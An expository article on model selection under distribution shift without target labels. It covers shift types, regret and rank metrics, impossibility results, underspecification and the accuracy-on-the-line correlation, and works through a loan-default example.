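# Choosing models for future or shifted data without labels from it: the estimators and their limits

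## The selection problem and how success is measured

Model selection means choosing one of several trained models. The usual method is to score each candidate on labelled examples that none of them trained on and keep the best. This works well when the chosen model is then used on the same kind of data. It is less reliable when the data change after the choice, as they do when a model built on past records is used in a later year or another region.

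Suppose a lender holds loan records up to 31 December, each marked as repaid or defaulted, and its analysts have trained five models to predict default. They must choose one to score applications throughout the following year. No outcomes from that year exist yet, and they will come in slowly because a loan has to run for some time before its outcome is known. On past loans kept out of training, the models' accuracy ranges from 86% to 90%. The analysts have to decide whether 90% accuracy on old loans is much of a reason to prefer the model that achieved it.

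The source is the distribution behind the lender's labelled records, and the target is the one behind next year's applications. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. The candidates can be separate models, checkpoints (saved states of a single training run), or settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate. A selection rule is any procedure that takes the data available at the time of the choice and returns one candidate.

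### Splits and recurring data sets

Analysts normally divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the candidates on the training set and compare them on the validation set. They use the test set for neither step, so it can give an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance. Validation and test sets can each be ID or OOD. For wildlife camera photographs, for instance, an ID validation set contains more photographs from the training cameras, while an OOD validation set contains photographs from other cameras.

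Much of the evidence on selection under shift comes from a few public collections of data sets. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets with shifts that arise in practice, including FMoW, iWildCam and Camelyon17. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) and *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) focus on change over time.

- FMoW: satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, by year and world region, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 on.
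- iWildCam: camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, with different cameras in the training and test sets.
- Camelyon17: small patches of lymph-node tissue slides from five hospitals, with a label for whether the patch contains tumour.
- TabReD: eight industrial tables with dated rows, for tasks such as predicting loan default, house prices and delivery times.
- Wild-Time: five data sets ordered in time, among them school yearbook portraits, hospital records and news headlines.

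Models trained in the standard way do much worse on the shifted part of these collections. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy on the training hospitals and 70.3% on a new one. On the yearbook portraits, where the task is to predict the student's gender, Yao and colleagues measured 97.99% accuracy on portraits from the training decades and 79.50% on later ones.

A drop of this size does not by itself make selection hard. It matters for selection when it is larger for some candidates than for others. If every candidate lost the same 20 points, the best model on old data would still be the best on new data. Some of a drop may also have nothing to do with the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. The heads are harder to separate where farmers grow wheat more densely, so even a model trained on those fields would struggle.

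### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of the input $x$ and the label $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. Common shifts are named according to which factor changes between source and target.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, new construction changes how satellite images look from one year to the next, but a picture of a road bridge is still labelled "road bridge". The shift can also be spatial. In Camelyon17, hospitals stain their slides differently, so the colours vary, but tumours are still labelled as tumours.

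In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that this is also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift. The survey's example of label shift over time is a pandemic, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Label shift can also occur between places, as when a species passes one wildlife camera every night but rarely passes another.

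Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* also gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that radiologists would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label COVID-19 afterwards. For the lender, the usual causes are a sudden change in the economy or a new loan policy, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). Concept shift can also occur between places when the classes are relative to a frame of reference, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes. For example, the same flat at the same price can be labelled "expensive" in one city but not in another.

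These definitions overlap more than the names suggest. Label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well: during the pandemic, a given set of symptoms makes the disease more likely than before. The change has a known form, though, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_S(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

Here $S$ stands for source and $T$ for target. Anyone who knows the new class proportions can correct for label shift. No such correction exists for concept shift in the strict sense, where $P(x)$ stays fixed and only $P(y\mid x)$ changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest type for any learning method, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs. Real shifts also usually mix types. For example, two wildlife cameras differ in lighting, background and vegetation as well as in which animals walk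 past.

### Information at selection time

How well analysts can choose a model depends on the data they have when they choose. At minimum, they have one pooled set of labelled examples, with no record of when or where each one arose. They can set some aside at random for validation or compute a score from the trained models themselves, but they cannot tell old examples from recent ones. Cross-validation uses the examples more fully by rotating the validation part through the data. It is still biased under covariate shift (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026).

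If the source data include timestamps, places or other domain markers, the candidates can be tested on a held-out domain. A domain is a group of examples with a common origin, such as one camera or one hospital. The lender can hold out its most recent year and test the candidates on it, and a hospital group can do the same with one hospital. But the markers have often been lost. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 tabular data sets from research benchmarks and found 53 that may have shifted over time, and only 15 with the timestamps needed to split them by date.

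A sample of unlabelled target inputs provides still more information. The lender has none on 31 December and perhaps several thousand by the end of January, all applications whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* adds unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS data sets for research on this situation. *TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes this situation from the stricter source-only problem, in which the model is chosen before anyone has observed the shifted distribution.

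Oracle selection picks the candidate that scores best on labeled target data. Those labels are unavailable outside experiments, so researchers use oracle selection to measure how much performance a practical rule loses. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained models on seven image collections and tested each model on a domain absent from its training data. Standard training reached an average accuracy of 67.0% when they chose hyperparameters on pooled source validation data, and 68.9% when they chose them on the test domain. Their oracle is imperfect because it uses a finite validation sample, only 20 hyperparameter settings and only the final checkpoint of each run. On one collection, Office-Home, it did slightly worse than the source-only choice, 67.1% against 67.5%.

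Most of what follows is about choosing a model with only source data, either pooled or with dates and places attached. The lender has only source data on the day it has to decide. Later parts cover what unlabelled inputs add.

### Estimating, ranking and choosing

The lender may need to estimate how accurate a given model will be next year so it can set aside reserves, rank the candidates roughly correctly so it can draw up a shortlist, or pick one good model to deploy. These goals call for different measures of success, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

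Research on estimation often considers a single fixed model. For example, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates the expected loss of an arbitrary model in a new environment before deployment, and tests the estimator on intensive-care records. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents estimation and selection as two separate problems, where selection aims to choose a model whose loss is close to that of the best candidate.

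Let there be $m$ candidates, with true target accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and estimates $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_m$. The mean absolute error measures estimation:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\hat a_i-a_i\right|$$

Rank correlation measures ordering. Spearman's coefficient, for candidates without ties, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s place in the estimated order and its place in the true order. It equals 1 when the orders agree and −1 when one reverses the other. Regret measures the choice: it is the target accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one.

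Suppose the lender's rule is to take the model with the highest ID accuracy, and consider two ways the next year might turn out.

| Candidate | ID accuracy | Future accuracy, year I | Future accuracy, year II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 71 | 78 |
| B | 89 | 79 | 70 |
| C | 88 | 70 | 72 |
| D | 87 | 60 | 74 |
| E | 86 | 50 | 76 |

In year I, A and B swap ranks and the rest keep theirs. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, a high correlation. But the rule picks A, which gets 71%, when B would have got 79%, so the regret is 8 points. In year II, A stays on top and the other four come out in reverse order. The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 0, but the regret is also 0 because the rule still picks the best model.

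The two measures give different results because a correlation weights the bottom of the list as heavily as the top, while a deployment uses only the top model. Spearman's coefficient also doesn't depend on how far apart the models' scores are. If B had beaten A by a tenth of a point in year I, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the regret would be negligible.

Mean absolute error is also a poor guide to choosing a model. Using the ID accuracies as estimates gives an error of 22 points in year I and 14 in year II. Subtracting 19 points from every year I estimate would cut the error from 22 to 7, making the estimates much more useful for setting reserves, but the models' ranking would stay the same and the lender would still deploy A.

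Choosing well therefore requires an accurate estimate of the difference between candidates, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. Han and colleagues prove that, when choosing between two models, the one with the lower estimated loss has an excess loss over the better model of at most the error in the estimated difference between them. The same argument holds for accuracies. In year I, A was 1 point ahead of B on the ID figures but in truth 8 points behind. The estimated difference was off by 9 points, and the regret of 8 points falls within that bound.

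A single regret figure is weak evidence of how good a rule is. The rule's zero regret in year II could be luck, since a random choice among five candidates is the best one a fifth of the time. Random choice has an expected regret of 13 points in year I and 4 in year II. The rule's regret of 8 points in year I is disappointing but still better than that. To compare results across sets of candidates, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, divide regret by the distance between the best and worst candidates, so that 0 is the oracle's choice and 1 is the worst possible. The rule's year I score is 8/29, or about 0.28. Random choice averaged 0.394 in their benchmark of image classifiers, so a rule that scores 0.4 there is no better than random choice.

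Measured accuracy also varies by chance. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated runs of the same training procedure, and the maintainers, in WILDS's *Get started*, advise against developing methods on that data set alone. With that much variation, a regret of a few points in a single comparison may reflect the random seed more than the selection rule.

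Regret also depends on the performance measure. Nakai and colleagues use the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images, and they caution that the model with the smallest gap may be mediocre on both. Even when the measure is accuracy, it can be the average over future data or the accuracy in the worst period. On the yearbook portraits, Yao and colleagues got the highest average accuracy over the later years, 84.25%, from a method that averages a model's parameters during training. Fine-tuning on successive periods in order gave the highest worst-period accuracy, 69.62%, compared with 67.90% for parameter averaging. Choosing parameter averaging therefore gives zero regret on average accuracy and 1.72 points of regret on worst-period accuracy, which is small compared with the 6.23-point standard deviation they report for standard training on the same task.

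## Why every estimate of future performance needs an assumption

Suppose the lender has narrowed its choice to two models, each using one yes-or-no feature of the application. Model A predicts default when the applicant's debts are high relative to income. Model B predicts default when the application came through a broker. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of all loans default, that each model is equally accurate on defaulted and repaid loans, and that the two features are independent among loans with the same outcome. In the source data, A is right 80% of the time and B is right 90% of the time.

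The debt ratio is a stable feature, so A will still be right 80% of the time next year. The broker channel is a spurious feature. Brokers happened to bring in risky applicants in past years, and that association could strengthen or reverse. In Future 1, it strengthens and B is right 95% of the time. In Future 2, brokers start screening their clients, so risky applicants apply directly, and B is right 10% of the time.

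The lender's records on 31 December are identical in both futures, so any source-only rule chooses the same model in both and is wrong in one of them. Its regret is 15 points if it chooses A and Future 1 occurs, 70 points if it chooses B and Future 2 occurs, and zero otherwise.

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. If two equally likely worlds produce the same evidence but have different best actions, every rule picks the wrong action at least half the time on average. If the wrong action is always worse by at least $\Delta$, the average regret is at least $\Delta/2$. Here $\Delta$ is 15 points, so the minimum is 7.5, and always choosing A achieves it. But the lender can justify that choice only if it knows that A's feature is the stable one, and the records don't show that and make B look better.

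A larger sample helps only if the possible worlds have different source distributions. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) bounds how often any rule computed on ID data, including cross-validation, picks the right data-generating process. The bound stops being informative once the sample is large enough. Futures 1 and 2 share the same source distribution, so ten times as many old loans would not help distinguish them.

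### Adding unlabelled target inputs

The unlabelled applications that arrive in January are enough to tell Future 1 from Future 2, because the models would disagree on 23% of them in Future 1 and 74% in Future 2, compared with 26% of source applications. But in a third possibility, Future 3, the broker channel stays as predictive as before and the debt ratio predicts the opposite of what it used to, perhaps because a new relief scheme pays off the debts of the most indebted borrowers.

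| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Applications on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% | 90% | 26% |
| Future 1 | 80% | 95% | 23% |
| Future 2 | 80% | 10% | 74% |
| Future 3 | 20% | 90% | 74% |

Each combination of the two features is as common in Future 2 as in Future 3, so the lender would notice a large change but could not tell which model it had made much worse. Choosing either model gives a regret of 70 points in one of these futures and zero in the other, so any selection rule has an average regret of 35 points across the two.

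Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version. Even someone who knew the full source distribution and the full distribution of target inputs could work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption left exactly one possible $P_T(y\mid x)$. For two classes, the proof supposes that two conditional distributions, $p$ and $p'$, both fit everything known. It then builds a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $p$ gives label 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. For discrete inputs, the classifier's error under $p$ exceeds its error under $p'$ by

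$$\sum_x P_T(x)\,\bigl|p(1\mid x)-p'(1\mid x)\bigr|$$

This is positive if $p$ and $p'$ differ on any input that occurs in the target. The same data therefore fit two different accuracies.

That classifier is artificial, and the lender only has to compare two particular models. This is easier because inputs on which the models agree add equally to both accuracies, so the gap between the accuracies can't exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree. If A and B disagreed on 2% of January's applications, the lender could pick either and lose at most 2 points of accuracy, with no assumption about the labels. At 74% disagreement, the same guarantee only limits the loss to 74 points, which makes it nearly worthless.

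Two reasonable assumptions can also give different estimates from the same data. Garg and colleagues show this with a mixture of two bell curves. The same target inputs are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift, but the two assumptions imply different errors. For an example with simpler numbers, suppose 20% of past loans defaulted, and a warning flag appears on 80% of the defaulted loans and 10% of the repaid ones. A model that predicts default for flagged loans and repayment for the rest is right 88% of the time. In January the share of flagged applications rises from 24% to 45%.

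- Under label shift, the flag is as common as before within each group, so half of the new loans must default. The model's accuracy is 85%.
- Under covariate shift, flagged applicants still default two times in three and unflagged ones one time in 19, so about 33% of the new loans default. The model's accuracy is about 82%.

The three-point difference in accuracy may not matter much, but a lender setting aside reserves would care a lot whether 33% or 50% of its loans will default.

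The same limit applies to guarantees weaker than an exact accuracy. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets, which are sets of labels that include the true one with a chosen probability. Without target labels, a valid and efficient guarantee for every class requires a restriction on $P_T(y\mid x)$.

### How far covariate shift helps

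Covariate shift is a common restriction of this kind. If it holds and the source covers every input that occurs in the target, the target error of a classifier $f$ is a weighted source error:

$$\text{err}_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\!\left[\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\right]$$

The weights make source examples count for more where target inputs are common. Ulichney and Coston extend the idea to selective labels, which the lender also has because it sees outcomes only for the loans it granted. Under their assumptions, the target risk is the model's expected loss for each kind of case, averaged over the target inputs.

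Both results need target inputs, and on 31 December the lender has none. Assuming covariate shift is not enough to choose a model from source data alone. If one model is better for salaried applicants and another for the self-employed, the right choice depends on next year's mix of applicants. The lender can ignore the mix only if one model is at least as good as the others for every kind of applicant.

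Target inputs may not be enough either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The two sets of inputs are close together, and covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels. A classifier that fits the source perfectly can still be wrong on nearly all of the target.

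They prove that for every learning algorithm and every sample size, some source and target satisfy covariate shift and have arbitrarily close input distributions, yet leave the algorithm with an error of at least 50% at least half the time. The proof uses two target labellings that match the source wherever the source has data and are opposite on the target points. Any classifier's errors under the two labellings add up to 100%, so its error is at least 50% under one of them. A companion theorem reaches the same result by assuming that some classifier does well on both source and target, instead of assuming that the input distributions are close.

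The paper also shows how this affects a choice between two candidates. In its example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Each candidate predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. A cut-off of 0.7 has a source error of 10%, and a cut-off of 1 has 20%. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Reweighting the source to match them selects the cut-off of 1, which is right on every target input if covariate shift holds. If the target labels are all 0 instead, that cut-off is wrong on every target input, and choosing by unweighted source accuracy would have given the 0.7 cut-off, which is right on all of them.

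These theorems are consistent with the weighted formula, which assumes that the distributions are fully known and that the source covers the target. The odd and even points do not overlap at all. Giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source would make the distributions overlap, but a finite sample would almost never contain those points. Detailed data have the same problem, since two loan applications rarely match in every field. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, which is usually cheaper than labelled data.

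### A bound with one unknown term

A well-known bound relates target error to source error without assuming covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a class $H$ of two-class classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

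- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the classifier's source error. Labelled source data are enough to estimate it.
- $\tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is a distance between the inputs. Take any two classifiers in $H$ and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs; this term is the largest such difference. It needs target inputs but no labels.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error in that distance. It shrinks as the number $m'$ of unlabelled inputs from each side grows, and it rises with $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is.
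- $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)$ that any single classifier in $H$ achieves. It is small when one classifier can do well on both source and target.

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ without target labels, because it includes a target error. The paper points out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ would have little need to adapt a source classifier. Its experiments on product reviews treat $\lambda$ as negligible, on the assumption that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. This is an assumption about the labels, though a plausible one for reviews.

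The bound is even less useful for selection than for estimation. Only the source error depends on $h$, so the bound ranks candidates in the same order as ID accuracy does. With A and B as the whole class and samples large enough to ignore the square-root term, the distance term is 0.48 in both Future 2 and Future 3, and $\lambda$ is 0.40 in Future 2 and 0.20 in Future 3. In Future 2 the bound is 0.98 for B and 1.08 for A, although B's true error is 0.90 and A's is 0.20. B also has the lower bound in Future 3, where it is the better model.

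Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that bounds of this family are usually vacuous on real data, partly because they have to hold for every classifier in the class. They also argue that worst-case labels are implausible, because nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail. If someone did, that model's accuracy would be 0%. This is a fair objection to treating impossibility theorems as forecasts, but Rosenfeld and Garg agree that bounding error under shift is impossible without an assumption. Someone who trusts an estimator because it worked in past experiments is assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift.

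### Candidates with equal ID scores

In the two-feature example, the model with the best ID accuracy may fail. Often, though, the candidates have nearly the same ID accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out ID data. They made such models by retraining with one small change, usually to the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as a network's starting values. They then ran stress tests on data altered or collected in ways that matter for the application.

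| Candidates | What differed between them | ID result | Result under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Random seed | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4. New photographs of objects in unusual settings: 25.9%, standard deviation 0.2 |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | Fine-tuning seed and starting values | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 55.5%, standard deviation 0.8. Unusual settings: 52.0%, standard deviation 0.5 |
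| 100 BERT language models judging whether one sentence follows from another | Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | 83.4% to 84.4% accuracy | Rank correlation with ID accuracy: 0.07 on sentences built to defeat word-overlap shortcuts, 0.40 on sentences with spelling errors |
| 1,000 genetic scores for eye pressure, fitted on British patients | Which of several near-duplicate genetic variants each score used | Similar error on British patients | Rank correlation between error on British and non-British patients: 0.135 |

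How much this matters for selection depends on the shift. If the ResNet-50 accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 50 would beat the average by about 5 points on pixelated photographs but by only half a point on the photographs in unusual settings. The low correlations are also unsurprising when image classifiers have almost equal ID accuracies, since most of the remaining difference is noise. They are weak evidence about candidates whose ID scores are far apart. For example, the BiT models beat the ResNet-50 models by 10 points on ID data and 26 points on the photographs in unusual settings.

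A model can learn to use a spurious feature without anyone noticing. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, and all had similar ID scores. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the networks' scores varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions under the shift, mostly at different points in the patients' records. The timing of blood tests partly reflects ward routine, which can change from year to year. In a preliminary test, removing the time stamps from training did not change ID performance.

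The problem also arises when a model's form is exactly right. Early in a simulated epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that rate. For instance, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=5$ and $\beta=0.15$ with $D=20$ both give growth of 0.1 a day. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 6% with the first pair and about 30% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Forecasters narrow the range with outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

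### Assumptions that make estimation possible

Choosing a model for another time or place also requires more than the source scores. For time, there is some evidence against relying on the natural assumption that recent change will continue in the same direction. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) took versions of a model trained on successive periods of news, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook portraits, and tried to improve on the latest version by averaging the versions or extending their trend. No method consistently beat the latest version, and the best step along the trend was sometimes backwards, towards earlier versions.

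The methods in later sections rely on the assumptions below. Pooled source data can reveal almost no violations of these assumptions. Dates and site labels reveal more, but they only show whether an assumption held in the past.

| Assumption | What would violate it | Can source data reveal the violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlapping support: $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed and the source covers the target inputs | A recession makes borrowers with the same finances default more often, or the lender enters a market absent from its records | Not for the coming year. Dated records can show past changes in $P(y\mid x)$. Target inputs can show missing overlap but not changed labels. |
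| Bounded drift: a model's loss changes only a limited amount from one period to the next | A sudden break, such as a financial crisis or a new loan policy | Dated records can show past breaks, but not one that comes after the last labelled loan. |
| Past shifts resemble the next one | A kind of change with no precedent in the records | Partly. Dated records can show whether earlier shifts resembled one another. |
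| Places drawn from one population: a new site is like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones | All the old sites are large city hospitals and the new one is a rural clinic | Partly. Site labels show how much the old sites vary. Whether the new site belongs with them is a matter of outside knowledge. |
| A stable ID–OOD line: candidates with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, along one line | Some candidates rely on a spurious feature that fails in the target, as B does in Future 2 | Not from pooled data. With several past periods or sites, analysts can check whether the line held between them. |

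## Choosing by validation accuracy: the correlation that supports it

The default selection rule needs only pooled source data. The lender sets aside a random fifth of its labelled loans, trains every candidate on the rest, and picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on the fifth it set aside.

The highest validation accuracy may be a poor forecast of that model's accuracy next year, but choosing a model only requires that the candidates rank in the same order on the new data. If target accuracy is an increasing function of ID accuracy, and the function is the same for every candidate, the best candidate on old loans is also the best on new ones, even if the function is unknown. Source data can't guarantee that such a function exists, and in Future 2 above it doesn't, so the case for choosing by validation accuracy is empirical.

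### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks and ran about 100,000 evaluations of them and their checkpoints. The models ranged from nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression to large neural networks. For each shift, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points fell close to one line, whatever the type of model, and usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

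The line is straightest on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where accuracies have little room to rise. It preserves the order of the candidates, so the selection rule picks the same model on either scale.

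Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted lines to the performance of neural networks, most of them from the same collection, and reported the slopes and intercepts in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD performance that the line explains.

| Shift | $R^2$, Miller and colleagues | Slope, Baek and colleagues | Intercept | $R^2$, same fit |
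|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 (small photographs of ten kinds of object, collected again by a similar process) | 0.997 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 (the same idea with 1,000 kinds of object) | 0.996 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 |
| FMoW (later years) | 0.984 | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 |
| iWildCam (new cameras) | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for models trained from scratch | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 |
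| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.40 | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 |

An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit value of 1.28. The CIFAR-10.2 line maps this to $0.768\times1.28-0.287=0.70$, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of 76%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the line predicts 84%. A five-point difference in ID accuracy therefore corresponds to a difference of about eight points in OOD accuracy, even though the slope is below 1. On the FMoW line, ID accuracies of 50% and 60% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 44% and 53%, so in that range a point of ID accuracy corresponds to about a point of OOD accuracy.

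FMoW is the most relevant of these results for choosing models across time and place, because its test images come from later years and Miller and colleagues scored each model on the world region where it did worst. The fit was about as good when they used average accuracy instead. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training images, which analysts usually vary to produce candidates, moved models along the line without shifting the line.

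### Weak cases

On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. Random variation between training runs does not explain this spread, because $R^2$ was still only 0.39 after averaging each model over ten runs. $R^2$ for the averaged runs rose to 0.77 when Miller and colleagues stopped training at the checkpoint with the best ID validation score. It rose to 0.95 when they randomly altered the colours of training images to imitate staining differences, although all the models then had fairly high ID accuracy.

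They suspect that this is partly because the new hospital's 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 photographs, they built test sets of the usual size from altered copies of a few originals, and the correlation became much weaker. A very large test set can therefore hold much less information than a set of the same size made of independent examples.

Near-copies can also weaken the correlation when a random split puts them on both sides. An early version of iWildCam randomly divided photographs from the training cameras between the training and ID test sets. The cameras shoot in bursts, so some test photographs showed the same animal in the same place as a training photograph. The fine-tuned models all had high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely, and the correlation nearly vanished. Putting all photographs from the same date in the same set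 restored much of it. The lender would face the same problem if its split separated loans to the same borrower, so it should keep each borrower's loans together.

### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting that produces a line. Two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common. Inputs have $d$ dimensions and scatter around the point $y\mu$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift rescales the class centre by $\alpha$, pushes it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the noise by $\gamma$:

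$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its source accuracy is $\Phi\!\left(\theta^\top\mu/(\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma)\right)$, which depends on how far the class centre lies from the decision boundary, measured in units of noise. Substituting the shifted centre and noise gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

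The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier, and the last term is each classifier's deviation from the line. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. With the paper's simulation values, including $d=100{,}000$, a typical deviation is 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 2 points of accuracy for a model near 50%.

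The argument requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the candidate models. Pretraining on data that resemble the target can put a model above the line, and an adversary who knows a model can choose a shift that puts it far below. The argument is also weaker for the lender than for someone classifying images. With the other values unchanged, a loan table with 100 columns would have deviations about 30 times as large as the simulation's, which is too large for the line to be useful.

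The noise must also keep its shape. Suppose the source noise has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that some directions are noisier than others, and the shift adds noise of variance $\tau^2$ equally in all directions. Each classifier's probit accuracy is then divided by

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{\tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}$$

This factor is the same for all classifiers only if $\Sigma$ originally had the same variance in every direction. Otherwise, classifiers that rely on low-variance directions lose the most accuracy. If the shift instead multiplies $\Sigma$ by a constant, the linear relationship still holds.

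Miller and colleagues tested this condition on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the test images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, but 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images. The model therefore accounts for one of the weak cases, but analysts can't use it to predict which real shifts will produce a linear trend.

### Choosing among near-equals

Researchers measure these correlations over models of very different quality, from nearest neighbours on raw pixels to the best neural networks. But an analyst has usually discarded the poor models already and has to choose among a few good ones.

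Suppose the line has a slope of 1 in percentage points, as it roughly does on FMoW, and each model deviates from it independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the line accounts for $15^2/(15^2+2^2)$, or 98%, of the variation in OOD accuracy. Among a subset of models whose ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the share falls to $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. The share falls only because the ID accuracies vary less, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

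Now take the lender's two best candidates, at 90% and 89%. The difference between their two deviations has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt2=2.83$ points, so the better one on old loans is also better on new ones with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2.83}\right)\approx0.64$$

| Gap in ID accuracy | Probability that the ID winner also wins on the target | Expected regret of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
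| 0 points | 0.50 | 1.1 points |
| 1 point | 0.64 | 0.7 points |
| 2 points | 0.76 | 0.4 points |
| 5 points | 0.96 | under 0.1 points |

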